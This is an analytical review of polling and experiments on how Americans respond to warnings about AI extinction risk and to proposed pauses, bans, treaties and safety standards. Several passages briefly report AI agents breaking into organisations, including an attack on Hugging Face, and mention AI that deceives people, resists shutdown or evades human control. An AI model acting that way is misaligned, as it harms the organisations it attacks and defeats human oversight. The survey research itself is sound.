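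Experts come closest to a consensus on the view that the risk deserves attention. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of 111 experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample was small, and some of the 78% must also be among the 43% who thought that people generally overstate these risks. A message based on the 78% would be honest if it mentioned the sample, but its claim would be much weaker than the climate message's, and it would not show that experts support a pause.

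The CAIS statement avoids the problem by listing names instead of giving a percentage. Readers learn that some eminent people are afraid, but not how many of their colleagues disagree. That may be enough to persuade people who assumed that no serious scientist believed in the risk. But readers can't conclude from it that the question is settled, as they can from the 97% figure on climate change.

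### A scientist or a news article?

The best experiment on messengers comes from Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two warned that AI's electricity consumption could rival that of whole countries. Each message came in two versions with the same facts and figures, one citing scientific work and the other citing "a recent news article".

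Participants rated AI's effect on the environment and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows differences from the control group. Values marked "about" are calculated from the combined effects, assuming the groups were equal in size.

| Text | Source | AI's effect on the environment | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
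| Positive | Scientist | +20.4 | about −2.5 |
| Positive | News article | +20.7 | −6.0 |
| Negative | Scientist | −28.4 | +7.6 |
| Negative | News article | −30.4 | about +3.3 |

The content of the message clearly affected people's beliefs, but its source made almost no difference to them. Brodeur and colleagues found a significant difference between messengers on only one of the outcomes they measured, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge. They also cite an earlier experiment on heating choices in which the content mattered and the messenger did not.

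The result for regulation is less conclusive. The negative text raised support by more than twice as much when it came from a scientist. The gap was about 4 points, and a rough calculation from the published p-values puts its interval at −2 to +11, so a moderate advantage for scientists is still possible. The two negative texts together raised support by 5.4 points, which is significant only because the researchers had registered a one-sided test. As in the climate experiment, beliefs changed much more than policy views.

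There are good reasons to doubt that this result carries over to warnings about extinction. Changing a few words in a paragraph is a weak way to vary the source, and readers could reasonably assume that the news article was reporting scientists' work. The texts also gave specific figures, such as Ireland's annual electricity use, that would be convincing from almost anyone. People can check far less of a claim that superintelligence might kill everyone, so they may rely more on who is making it. Neither source had anything to gain, whereas someone who runs an AI company might.

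### Do people believe company leaders?

Polling suggests that many Americans don't trust the people giving the warnings but worry anyway. In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Because those shares add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults must be in both groups. Their concern may come from scientists, the summer's break-ins or films, or they may distrust the leaders but still believe that AI could threaten human survival.

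In Public First's poll for Politico that month, only 26% thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). People who didn't choose "marketing stunt" may have been unsure or suspected another motive, so this is weaker evidence that most of the public believes the leaders than Landymore suggests.

People may also suspect the companies of commercial motives. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called their requests for a slowdown "self-serving" because slowing down protects the leading firms from competitors. He also thought that talk of danger could provide useful "hype & puffery" before the companies sell shares to the public. Even Altman dismissed a rival's warnings as "fear-based marketing" in April, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that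 consumers hate them* (2026), although those warnings concerned jobs and a model that Anthropic had released to only a few partners. Burry's argument is particularly awkward for campaigners because it gives anyone who accepts it a reason to doubt the risk and a separate reason to oppose the restriction, which would benefit the companies.

Distrust can also increase support for restrictions. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults in March and April. Researchers quoted Elon Musk's statements that AI is a "fundamental existential risk" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. His warnings resonated with many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. A person who believes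 the warning and distrusts the company has good reason to want government intervention. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times.

Slingshot Strategies quoted Musk's warning to every respondent and didn't ask about restrictions, so its survey can't show that the warning led anyone to support them. Musk is also an unusual messenger. Respondents' answers about his ownership of the chatbot Grok depended more on what they already thought of him than on the product.

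### Warnings replaced by an incident

The closest thing to a test of company warnings is a set of focus groups from the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

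In the August round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The researchers report a sizable persuasive effect and conclude that a real example made catastrophic risk plausible. This makes sense because listeners can judge an event for themselves without having to decide whether a chief executive is sincere.

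The comparison is still weak evidence. The second script also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, added one about dehumanisation and acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm doesn't say how many people took part, and it didn't use a control group.

In the first round, participants supported all six measures in the script, including a compulsory "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a more credible messenger might change what people fear without changing which laws they want, at least for measures that are already popular. The script didn't include a pause, which is more divisive.

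Company leaders' warnings also come with their own policy positions. When Altman backed Amodei's call in September, he said that by "pacing" they did not mean "stopping". Someone who trusts Altman could become more afraid of AI and less inclined to support a pause. A scientist with the same fears, or an employee who resigned over them, might lead people to support a different policy.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to read no warning, an unattributed warning, or the same warning attributed to either a university scientist or the head of an AI company, then ask everyone whether they support a mandatory pause. They should measure trust in AI companies beforehand to see whether distrustful people dismiss the warning or become more supportive of restrictions. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in support between messengers would take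 about 4,300 people per group.

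## What happens when people also hear the other side?

People who hear in the news that AI could kill everyone usually hear someone else deny it. Most briefings in the studies so far left out the denial, and the few studies that included it gave mixed results. In a 2023 poll, one sentence from critics barely changed support for a pause. In a small survey by AI Impacts, people who read counterarguments lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. In a University of Maryland survey, about three-quarters of voters favoured a treaty on large-scale AI after weighing arguments for and against it, but the researchers didn't ask how many favoured it beforehand.

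### One sentence from the critics

On April 3, 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", but did not mention anyone who disagreed.

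To test whether this had influenced the answers, YouGov ran a second poll a few days later and randomly gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question. One had no arguments, one repeated the original wording, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research.

Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, put a similar question to 2,444 people for Rethink Priorities. They wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added the opposing view of "other technology leaders". The last row of the table gives their estimates for all US adults.

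| Date in 2023 | What the question mentioned | Support a pause | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 | The letter | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| April 7–11 | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| April 7–11 | The letter | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| April 7–11 | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| April 14 | "Some" leaders, and others who disagreed | 51% | 25% | 24% |

The three randomised versions come closest to showing how much of a warning's effect remains after people hear the other side. Mentioning the letter raised support by 4 points, and also mentioning the critics reduced that gain to 3 points.

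But only about 333 people saw each version, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The letter may have raised support by as much as 11 points or not at all, and the critics may have lowered it by as much as 8. The pollsters conclude that wording seems to have little effect here. That is fair if they mean it had no very large effect, but reliably detecting a 4-point difference would take about 2,400 people per version. The April 3 poll was easily large enough, but everyone in it got the same wording.

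People who saw the question without arguments weren't new to the idea of extinction risk either. Earlier in the survey, the pollsters had asked everyone how likely AI was to end the human race, and some respondents must have heard about the letter in the news. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a short reminder, which is probably smaller than the effect of hearing the arguments for the first time.

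### Why the gap between the pollsters proves little

The question that got 60% and Elsey and Moss's question, which got 51%, both included a counterargument, so the mere presence of one can't explain the fall. Elsey and Moss cautiously suggest that their more neutral wording may explain it. At most, their counterargument was more persuasive, perhaps because it came from technology leaders instead of unnamed critics.

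There were several other differences:

- Leaving out "more than 1,000" made the letter sound less impressive.
- Elsey and Moss offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. YouGov's published results for the first poll show two levels of support, two of opposition and 18% who took no side.
- Elsey and Moss recruited people through Prolific and used a statistical model to estimate the views of all US adults. YouGov used its own panel and weighted the answers.
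- YouGov's second poll asked about the end of humanity before it asked about a pause.

The neutral option may have attracted some lukewarm supporters, but it can't explain the whole difference, because opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in the YouGov version with critics and 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Because so few people saw the YouGov version, sampling error means the true gap in support could be from about 3 to 15 points.

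Support can differ by about this much without any counterargument. YouGov used the same words about the letter in both of its polls, and support was 69% in one and 61% in the other. YouGov notes that the first poll came soon after the letter's release, but the order of the questions had also changed. We can therefore learn very little about counterarguments from a 9-point gap between two firms that used different wordings.

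None of these questions specified who would impose the pause. The letter called on researchers to stop, so respondents may have pictured companies agreeing to it voluntarily. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be why support for a pause didn't differ by party in their poll, while Democrats were more supportive of regulation by a federal agency. The 51% therefore can't be taken as support for a binding restriction.

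They also warn that people new to the subject may give "pseudo-opinions", answers they make up on the spot because someone asked. A warning may easily persuade these people to support restrictions, but they may change their minds just as easily when they hear someone disagree.

### When the counterarguments come last

Counterarguments had a larger effect in the AI Impacts survey. Grace and her colleague Nathan Young asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each participant then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The researchers ran four rounds with around 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round.

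In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed under it. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If the 28 who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this lopsided would occur in only about 1 in 80 surveys. Many of those who lowered their estimate still called the argument for the risk fairly compelling.

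The researchers then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. With 500 people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the evidence that the arguments raised estimates is weaker than the first round's evidence that estimates fell.

Grace writes that the average estimate rose "by about 1.3%". She probably means percentage points, since the answers were percentages. If she means a relative increase, the average of 24% would have risen by only about 0.3 points. Either way, the change is much smaller than the 6.8 points in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, where participants saw a whole article or video.

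Grace thinks the counterarguments explain why the first round had the opposite result. That is plausible, but she didn't randomly assign people to see them, and different people took part in each round. She calls the exercise small and scrappy. A proper test would show the counterarguments to a random half of the participants within a single round.

The counterarguments also came last. One commenter on her post suggested following each with a reply, which might reverse the direction again or cancel out the effect of merely seeing an objection. At the Harvard event, Soares could answer Kestin's objections, and estimates still rose. The audience there was very different, but a debate in which both speakers reply may preserve more of the warning's effect than a list that ends with objections.

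### The ten arguments

The table uses the published versions of the arguments and counterarguments from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The last column shows roughly how each argument compared with the others in raising people's estimates, according to Grace.

| Argument | One counterargument | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| People given vast power by AI may choose futures that others find catastrophic | Human values may be fairly similar after enough reflection | Among the highest |
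| AI will speed up the invention of other deadly technologies | Inventing a technology doesn't make its use likely | Among the highest |
| Events will move too fast for people to control | AI may help people to act faster too | Among the highest |
| Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so a superior AI would dominate humans | Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them | Middle |
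| Highly competent AI systems will pursue goals that are bad for humans | It is unclear that AI will tend to have such goals | Middle |
| People will leave most decisions to more competent AI and lose control | People already use far superior software without losing power to it | Middle |
| Nobody understands how these systems work inside | People have long used biological products without fully understanding them | Among the lowest |
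| AI will intensify competition that harms everyone | It is unclear how AI will affect competition | Among the lowest |
| AI will have very large impacts, and these bring large risks | "Large impacts" is too vague to assess | Among the lowest |
| Experts often put the risk at around 5% | None of these groups has shown it can forecast such events | Lowest |

About 45 people read each argument in the main round, so the exact order means little. Still, the arguments in the top group are about people misusing power, dangerous inventions and events getting out of control, which are familiar problems that don't require an AI that turns against people. Arguments about AI as a rival to humanity did less well.

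The poor result for expert opinion is unsurprising because participants put the risk at 24% on average before reading anything. The experts' estimate of 5% gave many of them a reason to lower their own.

The researchers introduced an eleventh text, a control, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of all the texts, although it ranked third from the bottom in raising estimates. Perhaps they were judging whether AI would make music, which is easy to believe. Overall, its results were much like those of the real arguments, so some of the small rise after the real arguments may have come from answering the same question twice, or from a heading that led people to expect a text about a threat.

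### How the answer format changed the estimates

Participants gave their estimates in a text box, on a slider or by pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. They changed their answers much more often with the slider, in both directions. Grace attributes this to the difficulty of finding the same point on a slider again without remembering the first number. Many of these changes were probably accidental.

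Buttons should have had the opposite effect, because someone who moves from 10% to 20% stays within the same range. Yet people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with a text box, which surprised her. Rounding can't explain that, and she has no other explanation.

The estimates people gave before reading an argument were also substantially lower with buttons than with a slider. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A campaign that used a slider before a briefing and buttons afterwards could therefore wrongly conclude that its warning had lowered people's estimates. Even with the same format both times, an average change of about one point is small compared with the differences caused by the format.

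AI Impacts didn't ask about restrictions in its survey, and a counterargument could lower someone's estimate of the risk without changing their view of a pause. Suppose a woman would support a pause if she thought the chance of extinction was above 5%. If counterarguments lower her estimate from 20% to 10%, she should still support one. Someone with the same threshold and an estimate of 6% might change sides after a much smaller drop. The effect on support for a pause depends on how many people are close to their own threshold, which neither pollsters nor AI Impacts measured.

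### From a briefing to a vote on a treaty

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland presents both sides more thoroughly. Its respondents read a briefing and rate strongly worded arguments for and against a proposal before deciding on it. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this a "policymaking simulation" because it puts respondents in the position of someone who has to make the decision. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text for accuracy and balance, and the researchers revised it in response.

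Kull and his colleagues questioned 3,610 registered voters online from February 16 to 23, 2024. One of the proposals was an international treaty on large-scale AI. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Program's results, gives the text that respondents read. The process went as follows:

1. An opening briefing explained what AI is and described its benefits, such as earlier detection of tumours. It then described current problems and the fear of some experts that highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm. It added that other experts found these concerns exaggerated.
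2. Respondents considered rules for AI that is already in use, including programs that decide who gets a loan or a job.
3. A second briefing returned to the loss of control. It reported that more than half of AI experts in a survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, "even possibly human extinction". It also reported that some experts considered such fears unrealistic and not based on evidence.
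4. Respondents read the proposal. Member countries would agree on rules for large-scale AI, including that human operators must always be able to shut it down. An international agency would inspect their projects, and members would put pressure on other countries to accept inspections too.
5. Respondents rated an argument for the treaty and an argument against it. Majorities of both parties found each argument convincing, but the one in favour did much better.
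6. They then decided whether the US should actively work with other nations to create the treaty.

In the final vote, 77% were in favour, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats. Support was 70% in the most Republican congressional districts and 79% in the most Democratic ones.

This result is much more relevant to extinction risk than a poll on "regulation". Respondents had read about loss of control and extinction, had heard that some experts dismissed the danger, and still favoured a treaty with inspections. The treaty would be a binding restriction, although it would regulate large-scale AI without stopping its development.

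The briefing reported the expert survey in the more alarming way, as *at least* 5% rather than a typical estimate of 5%, and covered the doubters' view in one sentence with no figures. Respondents had also considered several other proposals for controlling AI before they were asked about the treaty, so some may have supported it partly to be consistent with their earlier answers.

### When people find both sides convincing

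*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports ratings for each argument from a later survey. From July 30 to August 7, 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,202 adults about a proposal to require tests before companies or agencies could use AI for important decisions in areas such as health care, banking and hiring. Programs that failed would not be approved for general use. The table shows the share of respondents who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

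| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | The government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | Industry moves faster and has promised to test its own products | 64% |
| AI errors have already cost people wages and homes | 84% | Existing laws already hold companies liable | 62% |
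| Companies have used AI to harm their own customers | 82% | Customers will leave companies that harm them | 59% |
| AI can treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Officials could build their own political bias into the tests | 69% |

Many people evidently found both sides convincing. In the first row, the two shares add up to 143%, so at least 43% of respondents found both arguments convincing to some degree. Between 33% and 47% rated each supporting argument very convincing, but only 19% to 25% said the same of each opposing argument.

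In the final vote, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Republicans had found every opposing argument more convincing than Democrats had, yet they supported the proposal at least as often. People can find an objection reasonable without thinking it justifies rejecting a law. Steven Kull, who directs the Program, said that the public is wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

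Some of the support was lukewarm. Respondents rated the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and 70% rated it above 5. So at least 9% of respondents voted for a proposal that they found tolerable at best. They might stop supporting it if a real campaign repeated the objections for months.

These results are less relevant to extinction than those for the treaty. The opening briefing in 2025 again mentioned AI that people can't control, but the arguments about testing concerned bias, insurance claims and wrongful accusations of fraud. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports on six proposals from that survey, not including the treaty on large-scale AI. The 77% figure for the treaty therefore dates from February 2024, long before the break-ins and warnings of 2026.

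The only treaty among the six would ban weapons that fire without a human decision. Support for it was 81% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. The earlier survey covered registered voters and the later one covered all adults, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion.

### What informed opinion leaves out

Everyone in the Maryland survey voted on the treaty only after the briefing, so the 77% measures informed opinion but not how much the briefing changed it.

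Polls without briefings suggest that at least the majorities for regulation already existed. In April 2023, 70% of US adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs, according to Elsey and Moss. In February 2024, 74% of the Maryland respondents favoured a new federal agency for AI after hearing both sides. The questions and samples were different, so the 4-point gap means little, but there is no sign that the opposing arguments eliminated the majority and not much sign that the briefing created it. Elsey and Moss also cite a Monmouth University poll from January 2023 in which only 55% favoured such an agency, so polls without briefings differ from one another by more than 4 points.

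The researchers could have measured the briefing's effect by asking a random half of the respondents to vote before they read anything. With 3,610 people, this comparison could have detected a difference of about 4 points, though weighting would raise that threshold. Measuring the effect of the opposing case would require another group that read the same briefing without the opposing arguments.

A deliberative poll can supply the missing first measurement because its organisers survey a random sample of people before giving them balanced reading and bringing them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Afterwards, they ask the same survey questions again. Some organisers also survey people who don't attend, as a control group. A citizens' assembly usually involves fewer people, who meet over several days and agree on recommendations. Unless the organisers survey them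 at the start, those recommendations, like the Maryland votes, can't show whether people changed their minds.

Such an event would be a harder test of a warning about extinction than a page of arguments. Participants could ask a scientist who fears superintelligence why other scientists disagree, then ask one of those scientists to respond. They could also ask what a pause would cost and who would enforce it. But someone who ended up supporting a pause might have been persuaded by a scientist, the reading or another participant. To measure the effect of the extinction argument itself, the organisers would have to randomly choose which groups discuss it and compare their votes with those of groups that spend the same time on other risks.

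## Does support reach a ban or a treaty, or stop at lighter rules?

The Maryland respondents voted for or against a single treaty, so they never had to choose between it and something milder. Support for a ban is much lower when people have that choice. In several recent polls, about two-thirds of Americans approved of prohibiting superintelligence, at least until someone shows it is safe. But when the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban.

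### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

One of the strongest results for a ban comes from *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025.

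Respondents first got a good deal of information, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces. They read a description of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled people at a wide range of tasks, and rated reasons for and against developing it. They then did the same for "superhuman" AI, the survey's term for superintelligence. The second description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said that many AI researchers believe expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks.

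Respondents also chose whether and how quickly each kind of AI should be developed, from never to as quickly as possible. For superhuman AI, 30% said never and about 34% said only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure combines these two groups. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

Fewer than half of the 64% wanted a permanent ban. The rest would accept superhuman AI if developers met a condition, but the survey didn't specify who would decide when they had met it. Someone who trusts company tests and someone who would demand ten years of independent research could both have picked that answer.

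The survey also asked about general approaches to developing advanced AI. 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, with 12% opposed, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. Regulating AI like software, which sounds much milder, was also more popular than the pause. Respondents rated the acceptability of each approach separately, so the results don't show which one they would choose. At least 37% must have supported both slow development and the pause, since 73% and 64% add up to 137%.

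### Why support among the knowledgeable isn't an effect of information

Bryson Gillette tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do. Of the 24% with high scores, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the 15% with low scores. The Future of Life Institute reports that people who know more about AI "demand tighter safeguards", but this comparison doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them want restrictions.

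The survey can't show that, because it gave everyone the same descriptions and didn't randomly vary what they knew. High scorers were also older (nearly half were 55 or over) and better educated (53% had been to college, compared with 22% of low scorers).

The test score also partly measures fear of AI. The test counted "yes" as the correct answer to whether AI can already deceive people and whether it can already act to prevent its own shutdown, and someone who already fears AI is more likely to say yes to both.

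Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about the benefits. Among them, 68% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. If the groups differed only in how much they knew about the risks, low scorers should have rated the benefits as highly as high scorers did. Perhaps low scorers paid less attention or were less willing to give an opinion on anything.

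The pattern was different when respondents rated their own knowledge. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI, which put both groups among its strongest supporters. This may be because they know more, or because their jobs depend on AI. Whether informed people want restrictions therefore depends on how their knowledge is measured.

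### From an off switch to a prohibition

A survey that asks about several measures in the same format better shows how support changes with strictness. *AI Principles* (2026) reports how 1,004 likely US voters rated a series of principles on February 19 and 20, 2026.

| Principle | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly | 69% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
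| AI must not be designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 62% | 14% | 18% | 6% |
| Nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 45% | 24% | 24% | 9% |

Total agreement fell from 83% for the off switch to 69% for the prohibition. Most of those who stopped agreeing were unsure rather than opposed, possibly because the questionnaire hadn't explained what superintelligence was. A briefing might persuade these people most easily, but they could just as well decide against a ban once they understood it.

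The 69% may also be a little high. Before rating the principles, respondents had chosen between six pairs of statements that each set human control, shared benefits or accountability against faster development with fewer rules. In the last pair, 80% preferred the statement that AI should serve people and not replace them. Some people who had chosen that side six times probably agreed with a prohibition to be consistent.

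### Standards, a ban or nothing

A forced choice makes respondents pick between two stated policies instead of approving or rejecting one. The AI Policy Institute used this format in June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters, whom it recruited through online panels. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the options:

- **No regulation:** AI systems would face no rules of their own, and users would be responsible for anything illegal they did with them.
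- **Standards:** companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or from evading human control.
- **Ban:** it would be illegal, for the time being, to build AI more powerful than today's. Companies could build such systems only after more research had proved them safe.

Respondents saw two of these at a time. They also made similar choices about new local data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI.

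| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| No local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% to 21% | 63% to 19% | 49% to 30% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% to 47% | 44% to 44% | 29% to 54% |

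Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters chose the ban mainly to reject the unregulated option. That explains the numbers well, but some of the 78% who chose standards may also have been rejecting no regulation, without particularly liking the standards.

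The ban in the question would stop companies from building anything more powerful than the models of June 2026, including a slightly better assistant for writing emails. Someone who wants that assistant could reject this ban and still want superintelligence outlawed, so the 21% doesn't measure support for banning superintelligence in particular.

### How a majority can support both

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. That 82% and the 66% who chose standards over a ban add up to 148%, so if every respondent answered both questions, at least 48% held both views, which can be consistent.

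An imaginary electorate of 100 voters shows how this works. Each voter ranks the three policies from best to worst:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
| 42 | Standards | Ban | No regulation |
| 15 | Standards | No regulation | Ban |
| 8 | No regulation | Standards | Ban |
| 14 | Undecided | | |

In a vote between the ban and no regulation, the ban wins 63 (21 + 42) to 23 (15 + 8). Standards beat the ban 65 (42 + 15 + 8) to 21, and beat no regulation 78 (21 + 42 + 15) to 8. These totals almost match the poll, except that no regulation got only 17 against the ban there, because more real voters were undecided.

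The 42 voters in the second row determine the result. If a pollster asks them only whether they support the ban, they have to decide what to compare it with. Those who compare it with today's lack of rules will say yes, and those who compare it with standards may say no. Support for the ban could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 63% without anyone changing their mind about AI.

The AI Policy Institute's wording also matters, because it told voters that guardrails would address the risk of AI "evading human control". That made the standards seem to offer much of the ban's safety without its drawbacks. Many people who want a ban on superintelligence think that nobody knows how to build such a guardrail. A briefing that convinced voters of this could move some of them from standards to a ban, but these polls didn't test that. In the Oxford experiment, a frightening article raised support for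 a six-month pause, but participants didn't have to choose between the pause and standards.

A legislator who proposes a ban faces the same problem. The ban should look popular while Congress has no other AI bill to vote on, because the only alternative is doing nothing. But many of its supporters could switch if a rival introduced a bill requiring safety standards.

### What the data-centre result adds

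Support for keeping data centres out of the community fell 19 points, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative came with guardrails. The AI Policy Institute worded the ban identically in both questions. Even if it had put each question to only half the sample, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points, so chance can't explain the fall.

But this fall was less than half as large as the 42-point fall for the ban on more powerful AI. Many people oppose data centres for reasons that AI guardrails, such as a rule that stops models from helping to make bioweapons, don't address. In September 2026, about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres and worried about local water supplies and electricity prices, according to an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams describes.

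The 47% to 38% lead for standards over the local ban is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 9-point lead runs from about 1 to 17 points, and Democrats were evenly split.

Opposition looks even higher when no alternative is stated. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community. Axios also reports that midterm candidates of both parties have been quicker to embrace ideas such as a pause on data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backs a one-year moratorium. A local building ban is a binding restriction that could slow AI development, but people can support one without ever having thought about extinction.

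### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A Data for Progress poll found 68% support for his and Casar's proposal, with 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans in favour, according to Common Dreams.

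The 68% figure is for a package of a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. The permanent ban is also stricter than the conditional bans in the other polls, so it would be useful to know how many people supported it on its own.

The article gives the result but not the question. The wording matters because the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can resist attempts to shut it down. If the pollster included that definition, the description itself gave respondents a reason to support the ban. Including it would be fair, since it comes from the bill, but it would have warned respondents more than the word "superintelligence" alone.

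Data for Progress also published its results before the bill's text was available. Sanders and Casar announced their plan on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Voters therefore judged a summary, before opponents had detailed provisions to attack.

The 68% is close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation in June, and far above the 21% who preferred a ban to safety standards. We would expect this if people compared the bill with doing nothing. But the samples and the bans were different, and AI agents had broken into several organisations in between, so the match could be a coincidence. Asking the same voters to choose between this bill and one requiring safety standards would test the explanation.

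The bill would also direct the US to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The published result covers only the pause and the ban, so it isn't evidence of support for a treaty.

### Slowing down without stopping

Later that month, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, but Americans were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which gives them a reason to let development continue.

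This is consistent with the support for Sanders and Casar's proposal. Stopping AI completely would also end work on medical tools and translation, while their bill would permanently prohibit only superintelligence. A person could support the bill and still tell CBS News that AI should slow down but not stop.

Still, people seem to prefer the middle option when a pollster offers one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, slowing down was more popular than stopping. Public First offered only pausing or continuing, so some of the 48% who chose the pause may have preferred a slowdown.

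### When a restriction has a price

Most of these questions don't mention the downsides of a restriction. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while a smaller majority, 57%, wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two questions also proposed different measures, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole 22-point difference.

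The possibility of losing to China seems a more serious objection, although its effect depends on the wording. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, found that 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation, and 23% weren't sure.

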